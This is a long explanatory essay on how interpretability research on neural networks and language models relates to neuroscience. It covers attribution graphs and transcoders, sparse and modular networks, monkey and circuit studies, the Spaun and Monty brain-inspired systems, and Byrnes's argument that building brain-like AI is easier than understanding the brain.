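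The transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, and the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of about 21.7 per cent. Anthropic's researchers found that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into Haiku for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the examples they published are successes.

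The graphs are also large. Even a prompt of a few words can produce millions of connections between features. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Each graph covers a single prompt. To find mechanisms shared by many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the transcoder's weights directly. They found the weights harder to interpret than the graphs, though they succeeded for the addition of small numbers.

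A transcoder can also predict the right output through steps the original network doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this in a small logical network whose workings are known. Suppose that, in the original network, feature A activates B, and B produces the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, A can contribute directly to later layers, so the transcoder can produce the same output without using B. This needs one active feature instead of two, so the penalty on active features favors it. Anyone reading the graph would then expect silencing B to have no effect, but in the original network it would stop the output.

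The paper reports preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models. Cross-layer transcoders have the advantage of producing graphs with shorter paths, averaging 2.3 steps compared with 3.7 for transcoders that treat each layer separately, but the model may really take some of the missing steps. Ameisen and colleagues partly guarded against this with experiments on the original model, which mostly agreed with their graphs. The mouse networks that matched normal activity better but predicted the effects of silencing worse had the same weakness.

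### Models trained to be readable

Engineers can train a model to be easier to interpret instead of decomposing a finished one. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described language models they had trained with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This gives an artificial network one of the advantages that the table lists for brains.

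The models learned to continue computer programs. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Gao's team found a circuit small enough to describe in full. One early neuron becomes active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention mechanism uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

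On a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody could currently build a leading language model this way. Like Klinger and colleagues' experiment with pruned networks, the smaller circuits suggest that sparse wiring makes a network easier to interpret, though Gao's team selected its tasks for readability and brains did not evolve for it.

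### Is complete reverse engineering a sensible goal?

In 2020 Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and connection in a network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes Olah's programme as one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box and understand all its pieces. But in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) recommended starting with small portions of a network and extending them, because a whole network is very hard to understand.

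Several researchers have since questioned this goal. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that networks are complex systems, which people can rarely explain from the bottom up, and that researchers should study larger patterns of activity instead. Their view is close to Lillicrap and Kording's, that trained networks may have no short description. A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked out the Clock explanation of modular addition, reached a similar position after finding that simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it recommended choosing methods by how well they perform on practical problems.

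Gao defended the original goal in the same month. The best argument for it is that practical tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. A classifier that detects harmful requests may depend on wording that later changes, and a correct account of the mechanism should reveal when the classifier will fail. This argument is sound only if the account is complete where it matters. If an attribution graph has error nodes, the dangerous part of the computation could be in one of them.

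*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes growing technical success in the field, alongside reactions from outsiders that range from scepticism to dismissal. The two sides are partly judging different things. Tracing how a model produces one acronym improves on what earlier methods could do, but it explains a very small part of a model that can write in dozens of languages. Nothing found so far rules out a complete account, but the resources that existing methods need rise steeply with model size. For example, each feature in a cross-layer transcoder needs separate output weights for its own layer and every later one, so a 32-layer model needs 16.5 times as many output weights as it would with a separate transcoder for each layer.

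### What has crossed between the fields

Mechanistic interpretability takes many of its methods from neuroscience, including ablation and measuring what single neurons respond to. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, by Barrett, Morcos and Macke, treats the analysis of representations as a problem both fields share. The idea behind sparse autoencoders was also used earlier in brain research. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe natural images with as few active units as possible, and its units came to respond to lines of particular orientations, as cells in the visual cortex do.

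Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes DUNL, a sparse autoencoder for recordings from living neurons, which his group developed before such methods became popular for language models. Many neurons respond to several things, a property that neuroscientists call mixed selectivity and Ba regards as a form of superposition. Some dopamine neurons, for instance, respond to both how striking and how valuable a stimulus is. DUNL treats each event as adding a response with a characteristic shape to the recording, and infers the shapes, timing and sizes of these responses.

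Suppose a neuron responds to a striking event with 2 and then 1 at successive moments, and to a valuable event with 0 and then 3. A stimulus that is both striking and valuable gives the sum, 2 and then 4, while one that is only striking gives 2 and then 1. Averaging these two trials gives 2 and then 2.5, which matches neither response. DUNL can separate the two components within a single trial and a single neuron. But Ba asks whether the components it finds are the true ones, since a person still has to label them, and the same doubt applies to features in language models.

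The two fields share findings as well as methods. Olah used to think artificial networks resembled brains only superficially, but he changed his mind because his team kept finding things that neuroscientists had already discovered. The best-known case is a set of neurons in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, that respond to a person or character in photographs, drawings and written words. They resemble the cell that responded to Halle Berry. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, he suggests that such networks may be learning basic building blocks of vision. But a shared response doesn't imply a shared mechanism, as the fly models that reproduced the reverse-phi illusion showed.

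The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns that neuroscience's tools keep their faults when researchers apply them to artificial networks. One is the localisation illusion, in which an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. Suppose an output is *p* + *q*, where *p* carries a stored fact and *q* is always zero. Adding 1 to *q* changes the output exactly as adding 1 to *p* does, so an experimenter who tries only *q* may conclude that the fact is stored in *q*. Researchers have changed a language model's output in specific ways by editing weights outside the part that localisation had picked out.

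Another problem is the interpretability illusion, in which a summary that reduces a network's activity to a few dimensions can describe its behaviour well on the training data but fail on new kinds of data. Because artificial networks are easy to test, machine learning researchers have documented these failures in detail, but according to the article, neuroscientists have largely ignored them. Neuroscientists who silence a brain area and see behaviour change have the same reason for caution, and they have far fewer chances to test their interpretation.

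### What would count as understanding

AI researchers and neuroscientists don't always want the same thing from an explanation of a neural network. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) point out in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that AI researchers want to know how a network's parts contribute to its output, while neuroscientists want those parts to correspond to something in the brain. A perfect account of InceptionV1 would satisfy the AI researchers, but a neuroscientist might learn nothing from it about vision in monkeys.

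Researchers also disagree about how demanding the standard for understanding should be. Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Lichtman propose to define understanding by what a model of a neural circuit can do. Given the connectome and the relevant physiological values, the model should simulate the circuit's activity under varied conditions. It should predict the effects of silencing neurons, cutting connections or changing their strengths. It should also generate artificial connectomes that are statistically, and perhaps functionally, indistinguishable from real ones. They expect AI to do much of this, by estimating missing synaptic strengths from partial recordings and finding patterns in wiring that people would miss.

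They give up on simpler accounts because evolution accumulates accidents, some of them clumsy, so a brain may have no tidy design for a person to discover. They point to the worm, where decades of work on genes, development, wiring and behaviour have not produced a unified account of even so small a nervous system.

Their definition is too weak, because language models already meet it. A copy of the weights simulates a model's activity perfectly. An investigator can predict the effect of silencing a neuron by silencing it in the copy. Training again from new random weights produces another realistic network. By these criteria nobody would need mechanistic interpretability, yet Wattenberg and the people who build the models say they don't understand them. In the same way, a perfect simulation of a mouse brain would not give neuroscientists an understanding of it.

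Prediction is still a useful goal for brains, because nobody has such a copy, and the models of the worm, fly and mouse have only partly reached it. An opaque simulation can also lead to an explanation by suggesting experiments. Jain and Lichtman's second criterion is the most useful here, since a model that has only learned correlations will tend to fail it.

*Trading places* uses the drug L-DOPA to explain why a good predictor may not be a cause. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels, but it can also cause headaches. A program might learn to use the headaches to predict that a patient's symptoms will ease, but treating the headaches would not bring the symptoms back. The cause is whatever still predicts the result when someone intervenes.

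L-DOPA also illustrates control, another possible standard. Doctors can use it to change what a brain does without knowing how the brain produces movement. Control over language models is much finer. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, and the model then mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Changing a feature and getting the expected result is good evidence for the feature's label, within the limits set by localisation illusions, but it doesn't explain why the model activates that feature in ordinary use.

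The strictest standard is a short account that a person can follow and use to predict what the system will do. Such an account exists in outline for the fly's compass and for the rule that Gao's sparse model uses to close quotation marks. Olah mentions an especially demanding version of this test, which Nick Cammarata and colleagues carried out in 2021. They used what they had learned about a vision network to write a large piece of it from scratch, then inserted that piece into the model. If an explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the rebuilt part should perform worse than the original. Nobody has come close to doing this for a whole language model, and experimenters have no way to insert a replacement for a piece of cortex.

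## Building intelligence from functional units

Cammarata's team could write a replacement for part of a vision network because it had worked out what that part did. Some researchers propose building intelligence in a similar way. They would describe what each group of neurons in a brain does, then build and connect components that do the same jobs without copying the neurons.

The lobster's stomach circuit is a simple example. Prinz and colleagues found more than 450,000 combinations of model cells and synapses that produce its rhythm, but an engineer who needs the rhythm can ignore all of them and write a short program with a timer that switches PD, LP and PY on in the right order every second and a half. Building intelligence this way would work only if brains contain units whose functions people can describe, and if engineers can predict from those descriptions what the units do together.

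### Koch's argument for modules

In 2012 some people were predicting that computers would fully simulate the human brain within a decade. Christof Koch, then chief scientist of Paul Allen's brain institute, objected in *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012) that fully understanding such a system would require testing a large fraction of the interactions among its parts, which is very difficult. The institute later helped make the MICrONS map.

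The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains Koch's numbers in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch used the Bell number, which counts the ways to divide a set of components into groups. Three components can be grouped in 5 ways, and ten in 115,975. A single synapse has about 1,000 proteins on the sending side alone, and Koch puts the visual cortex at 2 million neurons. He estimated that working through the interactions among 2 million components would take about 10 million years, even if technology kept improving at the rate of Moore's law, with chip capacity doubling about every two years.

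Koch proposes reducing the number of cases by grouping components into modules, as engineers do with electronic circuits. For example, ten components might form two modules of five. Each module's components can be grouped in 52 ways, and the two modules can be together or separate, so there are 52 + 52 + 2 = 106 cases to test instead of 115,975. This works only if components affect the other module solely through their own module's overall output. Circuit designers can ensure this, but nothing required evolution to do so.

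Jogalekar thinks mapping modules is much more feasible than testing every interaction, but he raises several problems. Nobody knows how to define the brain's modules or how many there are. Adding one protein to a group of neurons might change what the group does in an unexpected way. The modules might also change from one moment to the next.

Koch's count is a worst case, since most pairs of neurons have no direct connection and studying most groupings would reveal nothing new. His argument doesn't establish that the brain has modules. Dean and colleagues treat this as an open hypothesis, asking whether the mind is "profitably described as a collection of relatively independent functional units".

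### Units that form during training

Artificial networks can develop reusable units that no one designed. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. In one task, MemoryPro, the network must remember a direction during a delay and then respond in that direction. In another, MemoryAnti, it must respond in the opposite direction, so a stimulus at 30° requires a response at 210°.

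The activity *h* of the neurons follows

*τ* d*h*/d*t* = −*h* + *f*(*Wh* + *Vu* + *b*)

where *W* holds the connections among the neurons, *u* is the input and *V* holds the input weights. Part of the input specifies which task to perform. Apart from noise, the input stays constant within each stage of a trial, so Driscoll and colleagues could look for each stage's fixed points, meaning patterns of activity that would stay the same if nothing disturbed them. They call the activity around a set of fixed points a dynamical motif if it carries out a particular step, such as remembering or choosing.

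In MemoryPro, the fixed points during the delay form a ring, with one point for each direction, much like the fly's compass. The network has to keep the direction in memory without responding too early. Suppose there are three neurons, the output depends only on the third, and activity is measured relative to a resting level. If the ring involves only the first two neurons, 0° might be (1, 0, 0) and 180° (−1, 0, 0), and the output is zero for both. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring tilts and the two patterns become (0.7, 0, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0, −0.7), so the output is 0.7 for one direction and −0.7 for the other. The trained networks tilted their rings in this way.

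Networks trained on both memory tasks used the same ring for both. The tasks differed in an earlier step, where the task signal shifted a fixed point so that the same stimulus sent activity towards a different part of the ring. In networks trained on all 15 tasks, the tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring, and the tasks that required remembering a category shared a pair of fixed points.

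Ablation supported this account. Silencing one group of neurons affected only tasks with a delayed response, because the ring no longer rotated properly when it was time to respond. The earlier stages of those tasks continued almost normally. The training did not encourage the networks to divide into groups, and any neuron could connect to any other. Much larger networks without noise also shared their motifs, so limited capacity alone did not explain the sharing.

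The best evidence that the motifs are reusable comes from training networks on a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze the existing weights and trained only the weights of a new task signal. A network of 256 neurons has 256 such weights, compared with 65,536 possible connections among its neurons. The networks still learned MemoryAnti. Training them first on just two tasks, one that required reversing a direction and one that required remembering it, worked about as well as training them on all the others. Networks that hadn't first been trained to reverse directions learned MemoryAnti slowly or failed to learn it.

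The 15 tasks share a small number of steps, and Driscoll and colleagues suspect that this is why the networks became modular. Two tasks that required judging whether stimuli matched had steps of their own, and the networks learned these tasks less well when they could adjust only the task signal. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar division in 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. Four used largely overlapping patterns of activity, while the fifth, which relied on working memory, used nearly separate ones.

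These units are not always separate groups of neurons. In networks whose activity could not be negative, the motifs mostly used different neurons, and silencing a group could remove one motif. Similar motifs formed when activity could also be negative, but they were spread across the same neurons. A wiring diagram of such a network might show no clusters, even though the network has reusable units.

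### Monkeys that reuse patterns of activity

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for reusable units in the brains of two monkeys. The monkeys saw shapes between a "bunny" and a "tee", in colours between red and green, and answered by looking at one of four targets. They had learned three tasks:

| Task | What the monkey judges | Where it looks |
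|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 therefore combines the judgement from C2 with the responses from S1. If the brain reuses its units, the activity that represents colour should be similar in C1 and C2, and the activity that represents the response should be similar in C1 and S1.

To test this, Tafazoli and colleagues trained classifiers on recordings from one task and applied them to another. Suppose two neurons fire 5 and 2 spikes for red in C2, and 2 and 5 for green. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 3 for red and −3 for green. If the neurons fire 6 and 4 spikes for red in C1, and 4 and 6 for green, the same subtraction gives 2 and −2, so it still identifies the colour. It would fail if C1 used a different pattern for colour.

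The classifiers used the activity of 480 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in controlling behaviour. A colour classifier trained on C2 could identify the colour category in C1, although the monkey had to look at different targets in each. A response classifier trained on S1 could identify the response in C1. The strength of the colour signal on a given trial also predicted the strength of the response signal a moment later.

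The monkeys had to work out from their rewards which task applied. When C1 followed blocks of S1 and then C2, the shared colour classifier's accuracy rose from 64 per cent at trial 40 to 69 per cent at trial 110, while information about the irrelevant shape faded. The monkeys seem to have strengthened the pattern they needed as they became more certain of the task.

Sharing was less common in the other four recorded regions. All five reused the response patterns, but colour patterns carried over less well between tasks in three of the four and not detectably in the striatum. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that shared patterns help an animal apply what it has learned to new tasks, and that separate patterns reduce interference between tasks.

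The experiment didn't test that second benefit. The monkeys had practised all three tasks for months, so it is unknown whether knowing C2 and S1 would have helped them learn C1. Tafazoli and colleagues also recorded the activity but didn't alter it. Showing that the monkeys depend on the shared colour pattern would require disrupting it and checking whether performance suffers in both colour tasks but not in S1.

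Other experiments fill some of these gaps. The review *Cognitive Control* reports that people can respond correctly on the first trial of a task that combines familiar stimuli, rules and responses in a new way. Classifiers trained on functional MRI data from familiar combinations also worked on new ones, but functional MRI can't show whether the same cells take part. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that one pattern in the medial prefrontal cortex held the memory of a tone and later the memory of a choice. Performance was better when the patterns for the two memories overlapped more. This is only a correlation, but it links reuse to success at the task.

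### What two joined circuits can do

Knowing what each unit does may not be enough to predict what a combination will do. *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs* (Dehghani, preprint, September 2026) demonstrates this with two circuits that neuroscientists often treat as building blocks of the cortex. In divisive normalization, a neuron's response is divided by the total activity of its neighbours, so responses stay in proportion as the overall input grows. In winner-take-all competition, groups of neurons suppress one another until only one group remains active.

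Dehghani reduced the competition circuit to two excitatory populations and one inhibitory unit, each either on or off, which gives eight possible states. If any one of the four possible inputs continues for long enough, the circuit settles into a fixed state, so no input alone can produce a repeating cycle.

A sequence of two inputs can switch the circuit's inhibition on if it is off, and off if it is on. The first input drives both populations equally, and the second drives population 1 more strongly. Suppose population 1 is active and inhibition is off. Population 1 stays active through the first input, and inhibition is on after the second. If the sequence repeats, inhibition silences both populations during the first input. The second input then reactivates population 1 but leaves inhibition off. The circuit therefore records whether the sequence has occurred an odd or even number of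 times.

To find all such effects, Dehghani listed every transformation of the eight states that some sequence of inputs can produce. There are 326, and 49 of them contain a cycle. The preprint uses Krohn–Rhodes theory, which breaks a system with finitely many states into parts that erase information and reversible parts. A circuit with only information-erasing parts couldn't keep track of whether a count is odd or even.

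When the winner of the competition set the input to a four-state normalization circuit, a two-input sequence made the combined system alternate between two states that differed in both inhibition and normalization. This joint cycle did not appear when the circuits ran independently. Dehghani then tried every possible way for the winner to set that input, and the cycle usually remained, so it didn't depend on one carefully chosen connection.

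For engineers, a few simple units may therefore be able to do much more together than their separate descriptions suggest. This also weakens Koch's hope of reducing the number of tests, because investigators would have to study how joined modules respond to sequences of inputs as well as single ones. It is not known whether cortical circuits use cycles like these. Dehghani describes the models as tools for exploring what such circuits could compute, not as replicas of the cortex. Real neurons are not simply on or off, and they do not update in steps.

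### Spaun: a brain assembled from described parts

The most ambitious early attempt to build a brain from functional units was Spaun, a simulation of 2.5 million spiking neurons described in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012). Earlier simulations had more neurons but didn't produce recognisable behaviour, so Eliasmith's team wanted one model that could perform many tasks.

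Spaun's units include a visual system that compresses images, a motor system that expands simple commands into movements, and a working memory. Five other units do jobs such as finding the relation between two items or judging a reward. A model of the basal ganglia controls which units exchange information at any moment. The units communicate through "semantic pointers", patterns of firing that represent compressed lists of numbers.

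To store a series of digits, Spaun combines each digit with its position and adds the results. It combines them by convolution, which mixes two lists of numbers into one. The simplest version shifts every number in a list along and moves the last ones to the front. Suppose 2 is represented by (2, 1, 0, 0) and 5 by (0, 0, 1, 2). Storing 2 in first place shifts its list by one, giving (0, 2, 1, 0). Storing 5 in second place shifts its list by two, giving (1, 2, 0, 0). The memory is the sum, (1, 4, 1, 0).

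To recall the first digit, we shift the memory back by one, which gives (4, 1, 0, 1). We then compare this list with each digit's list by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results. The score for 2 is 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9, and the score for 5 is only 2, so the first digit is 2. If we shift the memory back by two instead, the score for 2 is 2 and the score for 5 is 9, so the second digit is 5. The memory always stays four numbers long, but each additional digit interferes with the others. Spaun uses much longer lists, which reduce this interference.

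Spaun takes images of digits and symbols as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. An image of the letter A followed by a number specifies which of eight tasks it should do. The tasks are copying a digit's style, recognising digits, choosing among options with uncertain rewards, repeating a list, counting, answering questions about a list, finding a rule that rearranges symbols, and completing patterns. In the pattern-completion task, for example, Spaun has to continue 1 2 3, 5 6 7, 3 4 with a 5.

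The model recognised 94 per cent of handwritten digits it had not seen, compared with about 98 per cent for people. Its adjusted score on the pattern task was 88 per cent, close to the 89 per cent that people average on similar puzzles. When it repeated lists, it remembered the first and last digits best, as people do. Of 22 average scores from human participants, 17 fell within the range expected from 40 versions of the model.

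Using anatomy as a guide, Eliasmith's team chose the units, their functions, the format of the semantic pointers and the routes between units. It then calculated the connection strengths that would make each unit perform its function. *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits* describes Nengo, the software for building models this way. The team says all of Spaun's parts could have learned their connection strengths, but while Spaun was running, these strengths changed only during the reward task.

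Spaun shows that spiking neurons can implement a design made of functional units, and that the same units can serve several tasks. It is weaker evidence that brains use this design, because its designers supplied the division of labour that someone studying a brain would have to discover. Spaun can perform some new tasks using its existing operations, but it has no general way to develop units its designers left out.

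### Columns in software

Hawkins's theory leads to a different design. It holds that the cortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns models of objects. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first software based on this theory. In Monty, sensor modules convert raw data, such as an image patch, into a common format; learning modules use the converted data to build models of objects; and a motor system moves the sensors.

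All three communicate through a shared format called the Cortical Messaging Protocol. A developer can therefore add more learning modules, stack them, or replace one kind with another without changing the sensors or the motor system. This design is close to the version of cortical uniformity that Marblestone found most plausible, in which cortical areas share an interface but may compute different things.

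Monty's task is to recognise an object and determine its orientation by moving a sensor over it. According to *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), each learning module also contains a goal generator, which can send the motor system a request for a particular movement. For example, if a mug and a bowl look the same from one side, moving the sensor to where the mug's handle should be would distinguish them.

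Monty learns what particular objects are like, but its developers chose what it represents (objects and their positions), how its modules learn, and what their messages can contain. Recognising objects is also a small part of intelligence. Hawkins's theory requires that the same kind of module could also learn language and long-term planning, and Monty does not yet show this.

Hawkins's company Numenta has long argued against copying the brain in full detail. In a discussion of Jonas and Kording's chip study on Numenta's forum, one participant quoted the computer engineer James Smith, who compared the cortex to a processor. A processor's basic design includes a program counter, which holds the location of the next instruction. A fast modern processor works on many instructions at once, so it may have dozens or hundreds of such locations and no single counter for an investigator to find. Most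 of its circuitry exists to improve speed, reliability and energy use. Smith suggests that much of the cortex may likewise exist to keep unreliable neurons working together. If so, software could leave that part out, but researchers would first have to identify it.

### A model made of small circuits

A 2025 model from Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University is closer to biology. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* calls the model's units "primitives", circuits of a few neurons that each perform a basic operation. One is a winner-take-all circuit, in which excitatory cells compete through inhibitory cells.

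The primitives form four larger parts: a cortex, a brainstem, a striatum and a group of cells that add random variation to the model's choices. Simulated synapses and chemicals such as acetylcholine connect them. The model had to learn to sort patterns of dots into two categories. At first the random variation made it try different answers. As it learned, stronger connections in the cortex and striatum suppressed the variation, and its choices became more consistent.

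The model learned as unevenly as laboratory animals had on the same task. Rhythms in its cortex and striatum also became more synchronised during learning, as they did in the animals. The activity of about 20 per cent of its neurons predicted wrong answers. The team first thought this was a quirk of the model, then found similar neurons in recordings it already had. This is better evidence than the matching rhythms, because nobody had been looking for such neurons.

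The team didn't fit the model to the animal recordings, but they chose the primitives and brain regions and revised the design until it was consistent with known facts about real brains. The article describes one learning task, so it is too early to say whether the same primitives would be enough for a wider range of behaviour. Several members of the team have founded a company to sell applications of such models.

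### Systems trained end to end

None of these models comes close to today's language models on general tasks such as writing, programming and answering questions. Engineers train language models end to end, adjusting all the weights to improve the final output. They choose the layers, the attention mechanism and the data, but they don't have to decide which neurons will handle grammar or arithmetic.

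End-to-end training avoids the main difficulty of Spaun's approach, because nobody has to know the right units in advance. Training can also change a unit together with the parts that depend on it, whereas someone who redesigns one of Spaun's units may have to recalculate its connections to others. But the finished network comes without descriptions of its parts. It may still contain functional units, as Driscoll and colleagues' networks do, but investigators have to find them afterwards.

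Engineers can also combine a trained model with other software. For example, a model that works on a problem for many steps needs to keep track of what it has tried, and a separate program can store that information and return it when needed.

This composition differs from the kind the functional-unit proposal describes. An enormous trained network, whose own units remain mostly unknown, does nearly all the reasoning, and ordinary software selects and stores information for it. Engineers designed that software around the model's limitations rather than deriving it from the job of any group of neurons. In Spaun, by contrast, the intelligence has to come from the way many simple units work together.

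### Is building easier than understanding?

Steven Byrnes argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that engineers could copy the brain's useful functions long before neuroscientists can explain how its cells carry them out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do the wide range of mental work people can.

The first is that evolution can produce mechanisms that are practically impossible to explain. Byrnes's example is a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array. The circuit worked with only 37 logic gates, which seems too few for its job. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, didn't use all its transistors as on/off switches, and seemed to rely on electrical effects that a wiring diagram wouldn't show. Neurons have even more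 side effects for evolution to exploit.

The second part is that anything useful a brain circuit does must be useful for some reason, and people should be able to find that reason and write code that does the same thing. The lobster's stomach circuit, for example, has complicated cells but a simple job. Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns and choosing actions. If some process there improves the neocortex's predictions, people should be able to understand why.

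He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks many instincts originate. Evolution would keep an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, even though nobody could give a simple reason for it.

Byrnes concludes that the main principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. One reader objected that this compares an abstract account of human thinking with a detailed account of a worm's cells. Byrnes agreed that a human brain is far harder to understand in a like-for-like comparison. He meant that explaining a known set of abilities, such as conversation and invention, is easier than finding everything a nervous system does to help an animal survive and reproduce. For example, a researcher who only wants to explain how a worm escapes from danger doesn't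 have to determine whether a molecule in one of its neurons is a waste product or slightly alters its movements in a way that sometimes hides it from predators.

Another reader asked whether the project needs neuroscience, since psychological experiments can also suggest algorithms. Byrnes replied that experiments mostly reveal what people have learned, if the subjects are adults, or innate behaviour, if they are infants. Engineers need the learning algorithm, which he thinks is easier to find by combining psychology with evidence from the brain. A third objection was that brain-like software would need special hardware to be practical, because ordinary computers use so much energy. Byrnes estimated that a computer could be about 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker.

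A more serious problem is Byrnes's assumption that every useful function has an understandable description. Lillicrap and Kording's example of object recognition suggests otherwise, since the ability to distinguish thousands of kinds of object is useful but may have no short explanation. Byrnes can reply that engineers only need to copy the learning algorithm and can let the system learn the rest from experience. But his argument then depends on the algorithm being simple enough to find, which he presents as an intuition. He also admits that he didn't check the sources for some of his examples of neural circuits that have resisted explanation.

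Language models support his conclusion better than his proposed method. Engineers have built systems that converse and write programs, yet they still can't explain most of what happens inside them. They built these systems using a training rule that reduces errors, along with enormous amounts of text and computing power, rather than by first describing what the neocortex does and then writing code to match. It is still unknown whether the cortex learns in a similar way.
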